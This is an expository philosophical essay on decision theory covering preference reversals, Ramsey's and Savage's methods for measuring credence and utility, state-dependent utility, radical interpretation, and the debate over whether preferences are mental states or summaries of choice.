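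Loomes and colleagues explain that the result extends to any theory on which people rank all lotteries completely, transitively and continuously and accept reduction, but violate independence. On any such theory, there is some pair of lotteries for which the prices it is best for a person to state are in the opposite order to her preferences. A reversal between choices and prices therefore need not show that her preferences are circular, or even that she has made a mistake. Uzi Segal reached a similar conclusion in 1988 for people who violate reduction. Charles Holt had argued in 1986 that paying for one randomly selected task could distort the choices as well as the prices.

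These arguments apply only when people's answers affect what they receive. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran two experiments with imaginary bets, where answers had no such effect, and one of these produced the highest rate of reversals. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also found many reversals, both without payment and with a payment scheme other than the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The flaw that Karni and Safra found in a widely used instrument is therefore probably not the main cause of reversals.

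### Stable attitudes and constructed preferences

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a gamble by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two gambles offers no such starting point. In their experiment with buying prices, the size of the possible losses affected only students' choices, and the size of the possible winnings affected only their prices. One student said that his valuation of the long shot changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

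Slovic came to argue that people often construct their preferences in response to a question. On this view, someone asked to price an unfamiliar gamble works out a value from whatever the question brings to her attention, rather than reporting one she already had. A different question can therefore lead her to rank gambles differently. Others hold that people have stable attitudes, and that choices and prices both measure these with some error. Which view is right affects how we should expect answers to vary.

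If the errors are random, repeated answers should scatter around one value, and the averages from different methods should agree. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview with a student whose answers did not fit this pattern. He chose the safe bet over the long shot three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. His choices and prices each ranked the bets consistently, but in opposite orders. An experimenter could have sold him the long shot for 550 points, exchanged it for the safe bet, and bought that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer with neither bet. Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, 6 changed an answer after a little persuasion and 3 only after hearing about such a money pump, while 2 refused to change anything.

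A defender of stable attitudes can reply that people systematically price long shots too high, while their choices reveal what they really prefer. Most of the reversals in the 1990 experiment fit this, since the choices were usually consistent with each other. But if pricing only adds a bias of this kind, the people who accept the most risk in one procedure should still tend to accept the most in another. Collins and James (2015) estimated people's attitudes to risk under different procedures and found no correlation between the estimates. They concluded that reversals come from the type of response combined with randomness in choice.

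This counts against a simple bias, but it does not establish that people had no attitude to risk beforehand, because two very noisy measurements of the same quantity can also fail to correlate. To rule out noise, an experimenter would have to repeat each procedure with the same people. If their results agreed within each procedure but still not between procedures, the case for constructed preferences would be much stronger. Meanwhile, anyone who derives utilities from people's or language models' answers should say which procedure produced those answers.

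The experiments also provide little evidence of how common constructed preferences are, because Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched gambles with similar average winnings. The same students would surely have chosen a 99 per cent chance of 4 dollars over a 99 per cent chance of 2 dollars, and priced it higher too. A person can have a stable ranking of options when one is plainly better, and still construct a ranking when each option is better in some respect.

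James Cox and David Grether showed in 1996 that experience can reduce reversals. Some experiments with repetition and feedback have found about as many reversals in one direction as in the other, a pattern that random error alone could produce. Reversals may have become less common because people gradually discovered what the gambles were worth to them, or because they adopted a price they learned from the market. An experimenter could test these explanations by starting several markets for the same gamble at different prices. If people discovered a stable value, prices should converge on similar levels in every market, but if they adopted the market's price, prices should stay close to where each market began.

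## Recovering beliefs and desires together

Lichtenstein and Slovic told their students the odds of every gamble, but a courier deciding whether to cross a bridge is not given the odds. Its choice reflects both its beliefs and its desires, as did the choice between the mountain and valley roads.

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | Delivered today | Never delivered |
| Slow route | Delivered tomorrow | Delivered tomorrow |

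As before, delivery today has a utility of 1 and no delivery has a utility of 0. If the courier is indifferent between the routes, then

p(open) · 1 + p(closed) · 0 = u(tomorrow)

so its credence that the bridge is open equals its utility for delivery tomorrow. Both could be 0.7 or both could be 0.5, and every other value between 0 and 1 fits just as well.

Lotteries with known odds gave delivery tomorrow a utility of 0.7, assuming the courier believed the odds it was told. Ramsey's method doesn't need stated odds.

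### Ramsey's method

Ramsey began by looking for an event that the agent does not care about in itself, which he called ethically neutral, and that it considers as likely as not. A coin toss will probably do, and the dispatcher can check by offering the courier two gambles:

- delivery today if the coin lands heads, and never if it lands tails
- delivery today if the coin lands tails, and never if it lands heads

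If the courier's credence in heads is h, the gambles are worth h and 1 − h. A courier that prefers delivering today to never delivering will be indifferent between the gambles only if h is 0.5. The dispatcher has now found one credence without knowing any utilities.

The test can fail if the courier cares about the event. Suppose the dispatcher uses a football match instead of a coin, and the courier supports the home team. If the team won, the courier would be too happy to care much about a parcel. It might be indifferent between the two gambles even though it is fairly sure of a home win, because the delivery matters less to it if the team wins.

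The coin can then measure utilities. If the courier is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", the two gambles have the same average utility, so

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

Each indifference of this kind shows that two steps in utility are the same size. Suppose the courier is indifferent between delivery in a week and a coin toss between delivery today and never. Delivery in a week then has a utility of 0.5. The courier ranks delivery tomorrow above delivery in a week, but below a coin toss between delivery today and delivery in a week. That coin toss has a utility of 0.75, so the utility of delivery tomorrow lies between 0.5 and 0.75. With more outcomes to compare, the dispatcher can narrow the range. Suppose it settles on 0.7.

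The courier's indifference between the two routes now shows that its credence in an open bridge is 0.7 as well. For any event E, if the agent prefers A to B and is indifferent between C for certain and "A if E, B otherwise", then

p(E) = (u(C) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B))

For example, if the courier ranks "tomorrow if it rains, never if it stays dry" equally with delivery in a week, its credence in rain is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71.

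This last step requires an outcome C that is exactly as good as the gamble. As *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* points out, it also presupposes that the agent's credences in E and in not-E add up to 1. Ramsey's formula therefore can't be used to prove that they do. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have often confused measuring degrees of belief with justifying claims about what rational beliefs are like. He thinks Ramsey solved the measurement problem, and that his solution is in many ways still unsurpassed. Ramsey left some details unfinished, saying that working them out would be like calculating a result to seven decimal places when it is only valid to two.

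### Savage's theorem

Ramsey measured utilities first and used them to find credences. In 1954 Savage worked in the opposite order, starting by comparing credences through bets on the same prize. If the courier prefers "today if the bridge is open, otherwise never" to "today if it rains, otherwise never", Savage counts the courier as more confident that the bridge is open than that it will rain. He requires this preference to stay the same whatever the prize, as long as winning is better than losing.

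To turn these comparisons into numbers, Savage assumes that the agent can divide the possible states of the world as finely as necessary. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and the courier considers all 1,024 possible sequences equally likely. If it would rather bet on the bridge than on any 716 of these sequences, but would rather bet on 717 of them than on the bridge, its credence that the bridge is open is between 0.699 and 0.701. Longer runs of tosses give narrower ranges. Once we know the credences, acts work like lotteries with known probabilities, and we can derive utilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

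Savage's theorem places conditions only on an agent's preferences. If the preferences satisfy these conditions, they can be represented by expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique up to a choice of zero and unit.

The conditions are demanding. One is the sure-thing principle, which is the counterpart of independence for acts. Allais's choices violate it. Another requires that the states can be divided without limit, so there must be infinitely many of them. The agent must also rank constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state, and its ranking of outcomes must be the same in every state that it thinks possible.

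### State-dependent utility

An agent has state-dependent utility if the value of an outcome to it depends on which state of the world is actual. Suppose the courier's customer is a shop that has few visitors when the bridge is closed. The courier still prefers today to tomorrow and tomorrow to never, whether or not the bridge is open, so it satisfies Savage's condition about rankings. But it cares less about the delivery when the bridge is closed. Compare it with a courier that cares equally in both states:

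| | Credence | Today | Tomorrow | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier with constant utilities, bridge open | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Courier with constant utilities, bridge closed | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Courier that thinks of the shop, bridge open | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Courier that thinks of the shop, bridge closed | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0 |

For the courier that thinks of the shop, the fast route is worth 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 and the slow route is worth 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.7. Both values are the same for the other courier, and the two couriers also agree about every other act that leads to these outcomes. Savage's theorem therefore gives both a credence of 0.7, which is wrong for the one that thinks of the shop.

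We can produce as many rivals like this as we want. Take any other probabilities p′ that are zero only where p is zero, and let

u′(x, s) = u(x, s) · p(s) / p′(s)

for each outcome x and state s. In every state, p′ multiplied by u′ equals p multiplied by u, so no act changes its expected utility and no choice can distinguish the two descriptions. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane drew attention to this problem in 1990, and the economist Edi Karni did so again in 1996. The uniqueness in Savage's theorem depends on the assumption that utilities don't vary between states, and the agent's preferences can't show whether that assumption is true.

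Watching the courier learn doesn't help either. Suppose it hears a forecast that is twice as likely when the bridge is open as when it is closed. The courier with constant utilities raises its credence from 0.7 to 0.82, and the other from 0.5 to 0.67. Both now value the fast route about 18 per cent above the slow one, and they still agree on every choice.

One response is to include the state of the bridge in the description of the outcome, so that "today, with the shop busy" and "today, with the shop quiet" are different outcomes with constant utilities. But Savage's theorem then requires the agent to rank an act that yields "today, with the shop busy" when the bridge is closed, and no act can do that. Ramsey's last step has a similar difficulty, because it assumes that delivering tomorrow is worth as much when the bridge is closed as when it is open.

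### What Jeffrey's theory leaves open

Jeffrey's theory does not need constant acts, because it ranks propositions, whose desirability is an average over complete worlds. But it leaves credences open in another way. If we set the desirability of a certainty at zero, preferences determine only the product of a proposition's probability and its desirability, up to a choice of unit. For suitable values of a constant c, we can replace the two functions with

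p′(A) = p(A) · (1 + c · Des(A)) and Des′(A) = Des(A) / (1 + c · Des(A))

and every proposition keeps its place in the ranking. The constant must be small enough that 1 + c · Des(A) is always positive. Suppose a courier has credences of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in delivery today, tomorrow and never, which it values at 1, 0.7 and 0. The average value is 0.75, so we subtract that from each value to put the zero in the right place. The table shows the result of setting c to 1.

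| | Credence | Desirability | Rival credence | Rival desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Tomorrow | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.475 | −0.053 |
| Never | 0.1 | −0.75 | 0.025 | −3 |

The two descriptions disagree even about the order of the courier's credences. According to one, the courier thinks delivery tomorrow is more likely than delivery today, and according to the other, less likely. The credences become unique if there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be for the agent. But in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are unbounded and note that some philosophers think unbounded preferences are irrational.

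### Beliefs that are not probabilities

The rival credences so far have all been probabilities, but Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* describes the agent that Buchak mentions, whose preferences fit expected utility theory although its beliefs violate the laws of probability. Zynda replaces each credence P with 9P + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 for a contradiction to 10 for a certainty. The courier's credence of 0.7 that the bridge is open becomes 7.3, and its credence of 0.3 that the bridge is closed becomes 3.7. These add up to 11, but the courier believes that the bridge is either open or closed to degree 10, because it is certain of this.

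If we used these numbers as weights in the ordinary way, the fast route would score 7.3 and the slow route would score 11 × 0.7 = 7.7. The courier would then prefer the slow route, but in fact it is indifferent. Zynda therefore changes the decision rule too. For each state, we subtract 1 from the degree of belief before multiplying it by the utility:

V(A) = Σₛ (b(s) − 1) · u(A(s))

The fast route now scores 6.3 × 1 = 6.3 and the slow route scores (6.3 + 2.7) × 0.7 = 6.3. Every act gets nine times its expected utility, so their order is unchanged.

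This does not contradict Savage, because he proved only that one *probability* function fits the preferences when combined with expected utility. But it shows that we can't use his theorem alone to establish that someone's degrees of belief are probabilities.

### Whether the numbers are beliefs and desires

Philosophers have used representation theorems to say what degrees of belief and utilities are, and to argue that rational people have probabilistic beliefs and maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the theorems serve neither purpose.

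Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows which plan would endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, a representation theorem assigns him the same credences and utilities as before, which no longer describe his mind. One could object that such a Holmes is impossible, because states that have no influence on his preferences would not be his beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this objection adds a psychological assumption to the theorem, and that the assumption needs a defence.

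They find little evidence for such an assumption. Allais's choices and preference reversals suggest that people often violate the conditions of the theorems. Many of us would drive across town to pay 40 dollars instead of 50 for groceries, but not to pay 2,285 dollars instead of 2,295 for a computer, although either trip would save 10 dollars. Beliefs also affect us through emotions, so someone may leave the room to avoid a cockroach she knows is harmless. We could explain all this by giving people unusual utilities, such as a love of proportionally large bargains. But if we do this whenever someone seems to act against her own interests, "utility" just means whatever in her preferences her beliefs don't explain, and it is trivially true that she maximises it.

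A more cautious claim is that expected utility theory describes people approximately. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories at the same level of abstraction predict people's choices better, and that a rough description can't supply the exact definition that philosophers wanted. One might instead claim only that if our preferences satisfied the conditions, the theorem's numbers would be our credences and utilities. There is no evidence for or against this, because nobody has studied people like that. Such people might have reached their consistent preferences by some rule other than expected utility.

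One can also define "degree of belief" and "utility" as the numbers in the theorem. Under that definition, anyone who violates the theorem's conditions has no degrees of belief, and anyone who has degrees of belief maximises expected utility by definition. Telling people to maximise expected utility would then be pointless, since the advice would apply only to those who already do.

The argument that rational people must have probabilistic beliefs has the same gap. If it is irrational to violate the theorem's conditions, then our preferences ought to match those of some expected utility maximiser, but it doesn't follow that our beliefs and desires ought to match that maximiser's too. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Jones expects more utility from drinking the whisky in front of him than from anything else, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. He still satisfies every condition of the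 theorem if his preferences as a whole match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility.

David Christensen tries to close the gap with a norm instead of a definition. He says that if you are more confident in B than in A, you ought to prefer a prize you win if B is true to the same prize if A is true. This rules out Jones-like mismatches between beliefs and bets, but Meacham and Weisberg show that it doesn't require credences to be probabilities. Replacing each credence p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 into about −0.57, 0 and 1.33. These numbers violate all the laws of probability, but they are in the same order as the originals, so the norm recommends the same bets.

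Zynda responds to this problem by treating only the order as real. The courier could then really think an open bridge is more likely than rain, but there would be no fact about whether it thinks this much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. Someone choosing between a prize if 2 + 2 = 4 and the same prize if George W. Bush is an alien hardly needs to think. She would take longer to choose between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. The size of the gap in her confidence helps explain the difference in time, and the order alone doesn't capture it.

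I find Meacham and Weisberg's case against the definitions convincing, but it is less damaging to Ramsey's method if we use the method only as a measuring instrument, as Bradley suggests. A mercury thermometer measures temperature well provided that mercury expands evenly, even though it doesn't define temperature or prove any law of heat. Similarly, choices can measure credences provided that the agent at least roughly maximises expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg's objections are then a reason to test that condition separately.

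### Simplicity and explanation

One reply to Zynda is that his alternative is needlessly complicated, because its decision rule includes a subtraction that only cancels the 1 he added to each credence. Whether this matters depends on what the alternative means. The draft paper *Realism and representations in decision theory* asks whether such representations express different psychological models or are just different notations for the usual one. If 7.3 is just another way to write a credence of 0.7, simplicity is a good reason to write 0.7, but we learn nothing about the courier from that choice. If the two describe different mental processes, the simplicity of our formula is weak evidence about which process the courier uses.

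A better reply is that people's beliefs respond to evidence and affect what they say and what surprises them, as well as how they bet. Suppose a sign states that the bridge is open on 70 per cent of days, and the courier has nearly always relied on signs like this one. This explains a credence of 0.7, while the rival credence of 0.5 would need further explanation. But if the courier has just asked the shopkeeper how trade is when the bridge is closed, we have some reason to think its utilities vary with the state of the bridge. Both facts help us choose between descriptions that fit the courier's preferences over routes equally well.

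Accepting this reply means giving up on deriving beliefs and desires from preferences alone. Meacham and Weisberg would welcome that, since they prefer to treat degrees of belief and utilities as theoretical notions based on everyday ideas of confidence and desire. They would let psychologists find out how degrees of belief and utilities behave.

### Ratios of belief

Even if credences are real, it's not obvious that their ratios are, since ratios of utilities and of temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit have no meaning. For example, a credence of 0.99 may not be three times as much confidence as a credence of 0.33.

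Many theorists explain ratios of confidence by dividing events into equally likely parts. If the courier thinks the six faces of a die are equally likely, it is three times as confident in "one, two or three" as in "six". This explanation uses only comparisons of confidence, and it works for every agent that satisfies Savage's conditions. Edward Elliott argues in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* that it does not always work, and that the explanation must sometimes also appeal to preferences.

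Suppose the bridge may be fully open, open with delays, or closed, and two couriers have these credences:

| | Fully open | Open with delays | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier 1 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Courier 2 | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Both couriers rank all the possible events in the same order of likelihood. For example, each thinks that the bridge is as likely to be fully open as not, and that delays are more likely than closure. But courier 1 is twice as confident in delays as in closure, while courier 2 is three times as confident, so comparisons of unconditional confidence don't distinguish them. Adding comparisons that involve conditional confidence, such as confidence in closure if the bridge isn't fully open, distinguishes these two couriers but not some other pairs, such as courier 2 and a third courier with credences of 5/10 in fully open, 4/10 in delays and 1/10 in closure.

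Preferences do reveal the difference. Courier 1 is indifferent between a gamble that yields two units of utility if the bridge is closed and one that yields one unit if there are delays, with nothing otherwise. Courier 2 requires three units on the bridge to match the same gamble on delays. Elliott calls these ratios "exchange rates" between states. Like Ramsey, he measures utilities before credences, using an event that the agent considers as likely as not. His theorem gives conditions under which the exchange rates determine a unique probability function, even when comparisons of confidence do not.

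He also proves that, in these cases, any numbers that can replace the credences in the formula Σ c(E) · u must be proportional to them. We could write 70 and 30 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, but not 7.3 and 3.7. Zynda can use numbers that aren't proportional to the credences only because he combines them with utilities by a different rule.

Elliott compares credence to density. We can explain what it means for one rod to be twice as long as another by laying two copies of the shorter rod end to end to match the longer one. But two identical blocks of lead side by side are no denser than one, so we explain ratios of density through mass and volume, and density is still a real property. Similarly, the meaning of "twice as confident" can depend on how confidence combines with utility, and confidence can still be more than a pattern of preference.

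Elliott's account strengthens Meacham and Weisberg's claim that the size of a credence matters as well as its order. But it doesn't answer their main challenge, since he assumes that credences are real psychological quantities and that expected utility theory is the right account of what they do. He also assigns each outcome the same utility in every state. A courier that cares more about deliveries when the shop is busy could therefore have the same exchange rates as a courier with different credences and constant utilities.

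### Reading a whole mind from behaviour

David Lewis and Donald Davidson hoped to recover even more, and asked whether an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about someone, but nothing about her mind or language, could work out everything she believes, wants and means. Philosophers call this radical interpretation. If it is possible, then physical facts settle what people think, as physicalists about the mind maintain.

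Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reconstruct the argument that the interpreter could succeed, calling the person Karla. The interpreter infers Karla's preferences from her physical behaviour and dispositions. If these preferences satisfy the conditions of Jeffrey's theory, a theorem by Ethan Bolker shows that some credences and utilities represent them. Lewis thought that decision theory systematises what everyone already knows about belief, desire and choice, and therefore that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be in states that play the roles the theory describes. On this view, Holmes could not have Moriarty's beliefs and desires while keeping his own preferences, and the gap that Meacham and Weisberg found would close.

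Davidson rejected Ramsey's method because the interpreter would have to describe gambles to Karla in words she understood. He proposed instead to observe which of her own sentences she would rather have true. The interpreter would use patterns in these preferences to identify a word or phrase that means "not both", which can be used to define "not", "and" and "or". The interpreter would then use Jeffrey's theory to work out which sentences Karla holds true, and assign meanings that make as many of them true as possible. Davidson called this rule for assigning meanings the principle of charity.

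Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing representation theorem has at least one of three problems for the interpreter: it leaves the agent's beliefs undetermined, it assumes too much about the agent's preferences, or it requires information that the physical facts do not provide.

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences don't determine her beliefs. Suppose Karla wants a successful career and is more confident that she will have one and it will snow in Copenhagen than that she will have one and it will snow in London. Her preferences also fit credences in the opposite order. For Davidson, this affects what her words mean. Suppose Karla holds a sentence true when her credence in it is above 0.5. If one set of credences that fits her preferences gives two sentences 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the interpreter can't tell which sentence to interpret as true.

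Savage's theorem avoids this by making assumptions that are too strong. It requires a constant act for every outcome, meaning an act that has that outcome whatever happens. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough. But even one such act must have the same outcome whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Karla may never have considered such an act, and may think it impossible. She would probably have no beliefs if having them required preferences about such acts.

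Other theorists add information to Jeffrey's framework. James Joyce adds a ranking of propositions by how confident the agent is in them, which together with her preferences determines unique credences. The interpreter can't use this ranking, because it is part of what he is trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might rather learn that white wine will be served if there is chicken than that beer will be served if there is beef. An interpreter can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson see no way to offer her a choice that would reveal her preference between the conditionals themselves.

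Lewis and Davidson both allowed for some indeterminacy. Davidson compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But changing the temperature scale never reverses which of two days is warmer, while switching between the rival credences in Jeffrey's theory can reverse which of two events Karla thinks more likely. Lewis thought any indeterminacy left at the end would be real confusion in the person, like the conflicting desires of a compulsive thief. If too much indeterminacy remained, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints on interpretation.

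Lewis's own version of charity already requires that Karla's beliefs be reasonable given her evidence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that to apply it, the interpreter must first know what she takes her evidence to be and what she believed before she had it. This seems to me too quick, because it assumes that the interpreter must settle those questions first, when he could instead compare complete interpretations of Karla and ask which makes the best sense of her choices and evidence together. For example, the courier's preferences fit a credence of either 0.1 or 0.025 in never delivering. If it has seen one parcel in ten go undelivered, 0.1 fits that evidence better. Williams has developed a proposal of this general kind, in which the interpreter chooses the interpretation that makes Karla most responsive to her reasons. Hattiangadi argued in 2020 that this still does not determine her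 beliefs and desires.

Even if the trilemma is sound, it applies only to an interpreter who starts from physical facts alone. A dispatcher who shares a language with the courier can ask how likely the bridge is to be open and check whether the answers match what happens on the road. The dispatcher still has to judge whether the courier is being honest, but does not have to infer all its beliefs and desires from its choice of route.

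## Whether preferences are mental states or summaries of choice

If a dispatcher asks the courier how likely the bridge is to be open and uses the answer to interpret its choice of route, the dispatcher is relying on more than the courier's choices. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in their 2008 essay *The Case for Mindless Economics* that economists should do without such answers. The essay revived the dispute between behaviourists, who take a preference to be a summary of choices, and mentalists, who take it to be a state of mind.

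### An economics of choice alone

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in the essay:

- Economists should test their theories only against evidence about what people choose.
- The whole content of an economic theory lies in what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent.
- An economic theory should represent choices, ideally by describing each person as maximising some function.

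Gul and Pesendorfer therefore define preference in terms of choice: someone prefers x to y "if and only if, given the opportunity, the individual would choose x over y" (quoted in Moscati 2021, *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*). On this definition, the steady courier and the cautious courier have the same preferences and the same utilities because they make the same choices between all lotteries, and economists would have nothing further to discover about which of them dislikes risk.

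Dietrich and List assume that Gul and Pesendorfer talk about beliefs and desires in everyday life like everyone else, and that they want to exclude them only from economics as a science. Psychologists once held similar views about their own subject but gave them up, partly because of Noam Chomsky's 1959 criticism of B. F. Skinner. Children learning to speak hardly ever make certain mistakes that they would make if they learned by random trial and error, so Chomsky concluded that a theory of language learning has to include something in the child's mind.

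Don Ross defends Gul and Pesendorfer by arguing that economics is mainly about markets. On his view, an economist who studies the total demand for coffee can ignore the peculiarities of individual coffee drinkers. Moscati answers that many economists have spent about forty years building models of individual decisions, and that Ross's defence does not help anyone understand those models.

### Choice as evidence of preference

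Dietrich and List reply that the evidence a science can use is not fixed in advance. For a long time physicists could not detect the Higgs boson, and biologists could see much less before they had good microscopes. Economists might likewise come to use what people say, or measurements of the body and brain, as evidence. In 1955, Harsanyi had already named two indicators of utility, people's choices and the satisfaction they express. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content cannot be elicited by any general choice procedure.

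Even if choices were the only evidence of preferences, it would not follow that theories of preference are only about choices. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how the owners lived. Dietrich and List call it a fallacy to conclude that preferences do not exist because nobody can observe them. Physicists see only the trails that electrons leave in a cloud chamber, yet few people doubt that electrons exist.

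Experiments have to determine whether people maximise anything. Herbert Simon proposed that people often settle for an option that is good enough, and Gerd Gigerenzer that they use quick rules of thumb. Both may be wrong, but an economist who rejects their theories merely because they contain no function to maximise is assuming, without testing it, that people maximise something.

Dietrich and List then distinguish two positions that economists call revealed preference theory. On the epistemological version, choices are the only evidence economists may use. On the ontological version, choices and patterns of choice are also the only real things that economic theories describe. An economist can accept the restriction on evidence, perhaps to keep economics distinct from psychology, and still believe that choices are evidence of a state in the chooser's mind. The word "revealed" even suggests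 this, since people normally say that a thing reveals something beyond itself.

They illustrate the difference with another of Sen's dinner guests. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, she takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, she takes the small one, although at home she always takes the biggest. She may be following a rule of politeness, or she may want the other guests to think well of her. Both explanations fit her choices at the table, but under each she would give a different reason if she answered honestly, and she might act differently when nobody was watching.

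The second of these differences is not a problem for a behaviourist. If the two explanations predict different choices when the guest is alone, they are different theories by Gul and Pesendorfer's own standard, and an economist can test them by observing what she chooses then. Behaviourists and mentalists disagree only about explanations that agree on every choice the guest could make. A mentalist holds that her thoughts still make one of those explanations true.

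Dietrich and List also give a positive argument that preferences exist. Scientists normally accept that a thing exists if their best theory could not be true without it, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theory. The best theories of economic decisions all contain something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs. If economics is a normal science, economists should therefore accept, at least provisionally, that people really have such states.

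Moscati objects that it is unclear which theory is best. Theories in the tradition of Simon and Gigerenzer contain rules of thumb but no preferences. By the same reasoning, someone who favoured those theories should believe in the rules and not in preferences, so the argument does not show which of the two to believe in. The objection seems right, and Dietrich and List would struggle to reject it, because they cite the same theories as serious contenders when they criticise the claim about method. Their argument does succeed against an economist who relies on a theory of preferences while denying that preferences exist.

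### Total comparative evaluations

Mentalists disagree about which mental state a preference is. Hausman takes it to be a total comparative evaluation, meaning a ranking of alternatives that takes into account everything the agent regards as relevant. Suppose a human courier enjoys the valley road more, but he has promised a customer to deliver today, which only the mountain road allows, and he judges that the promise matters more. In conversation he may well say that he would prefer the valley road, but in Hausman's sense he prefers the mountain road, because his ranking already takes the promise into account.

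Such a preference is the result of thinking. Moscati quotes Hausman's remark that preferences are "more cognitive, more like judgments" than desires. An agent can consult such a judgement when deciding what to do and cite it afterwards as a reason. The agent can also fail to act on it, like the woman who thinks the morning run would be better but stays in bed.

On Hausman's account, anyone whose preferences are complete must have compared everything she might ever have to choose between. He concedes that this is demanding and calls it a "remarkable intellectual achievement".

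### Functionalism

Functionalists identify a mental state by what it does, just as anything that pumps an animal's blood is a heart, whatever it is made of. On this view, any state that works together with beliefs to move an agent to act is a preference or a desire. In Dietrich and List's example, Franz goes to Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that there is some at Starbucks and none in his office. This explanation does not require him to have compared every available drink.

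Observers can also ascribe beliefs and desires to animals. Suppose a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. An observer who assumes that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen can also predict what it will do if it smells food in the living room. Nobody could predict this by tracing the cat's nerve activity. Dietrich and List therefore oppose replacing economics with neuroscience as firmly as they oppose leaving out the mind, and they think Gul and Pesendorfer often confuse the mind with the brain.

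They need only claim that playing this role is good evidence that a state is a mental state, which is a weaker claim than functionalism. This leaves open whether conscious experience is also part of having a preference.

Mentalists of both kinds have usually rejected behaviourism because, on that view, preferences cannot explain choices. People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and desires, a practice that philosophers call folk psychology. Decision theory seems to offer a more exact version of these explanations if preferences are mental states. But if "she prefers coffee" means only that she chooses coffee, her preference cannot explain why she chose it.

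### Thoma's coffee and tea

Thoma accepts that decision theorists may want explanations of this kind, but denies that they need mental preferences to get them. Her example is again her own switch from coffee to tea before an important meeting. Her flatmate easily explains both choices by Thoma's liking for the taste of coffee and her wish to stay calm.

Suppose the flatmate wants to represent her choices with a preference relation. If the only outcomes are "coffee" and "tea", she has chosen each over the other, so she would have to be indifferent. But he knows she isn't, because on either day she would have made the same drink even if she had had to look for it. So he must describe the outcomes more fully, for example as "tea before an important meeting". To cover other mornings, he must also include whether she is late, whether the coffee is running out, and whether a tea drinker she wants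 to impress is present.

If five circumstances can each be present or absent, there are 32 kinds of morning and, with two drinks, 64 outcomes. A complete ranking of these covers 2,016 pairs. A mentalist who treats the preferences in the theory as mental states must suppose that the agent has an attitude to each pair, including pairs in which one morning has a meeting and the other does not.

In her own explanation, the flatmate cited only attitudes to what Thoma calls coarse-grained states of affairs, such as tasting coffee or being calm at a meeting. A useful decision-theoretic model needs fine-grained outcomes, because her choices look consistent only when the outcome descriptions include everything that can affect those choices. Thoma argues that attitudes to fine-grained outcomes explain very little, and that many people who choose sensibly do not have them.

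She illustrates how little they explain with a child swapping cards that show mythical creatures. An adult asks the child why she picked a certain card, and the child answers, "because I preferred it". The adult has learned almost nothing. Replacing "it" with a full description of the card and the swap would not help, since the adult still could not tell which features the child liked and which she put up with. The adult wants to hear that the card completes a set, or that the creature is useful in a later game. Such an answer also explains other swaps, whereas a preference for this card in exactly these circumstances explains only this one.

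Decision theory can help an observer find the coarse-grained attitudes. If the record shows that the woman drinks tea on most meeting days and coffee on most other days, the observer can infer that she wants to stay calm. But this inference works just as well if the preferences in the record are only patterns of choice. A mentalist may think it safer to start from her preferences than from her choices. Thoma answers that the two differ only when she acts against her preference. In that case her preference does not explain what she did, and in every other case her choice is equally good evidence.

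Her argument that people often lack fine-grained attitudes uses the example of another morning, when she is half asleep, has no meeting and isn't late. She thinks of coffee and makes some. If she had a meeting, she would have stopped to think about the caffeine, so her choices are consistent once the outcomes are described in full. Yet she has never compared "coffee on a morning with no meeting when I am not late" with anything. Decision theory therefore applies to her that morning if preferences are patterns of choice, but not if they are mental states.

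Thoma argues that there is nothing irrational about making the coffee while half asleep, so decision theory can't leave such choices out on the ground that it is meant only for rational ones. She makes the coffee intentionally and for a reason, the taste. She knows that coffee also makes her leave the house five minutes later than tea would, but she doesn't intend this. If the taste really does matter more to her than these other effects, she has done what serves her desires best without having weighed them. Thoma also cites evidence that people are often happier with a decision afterwards if they did not analyse their reasons for it.

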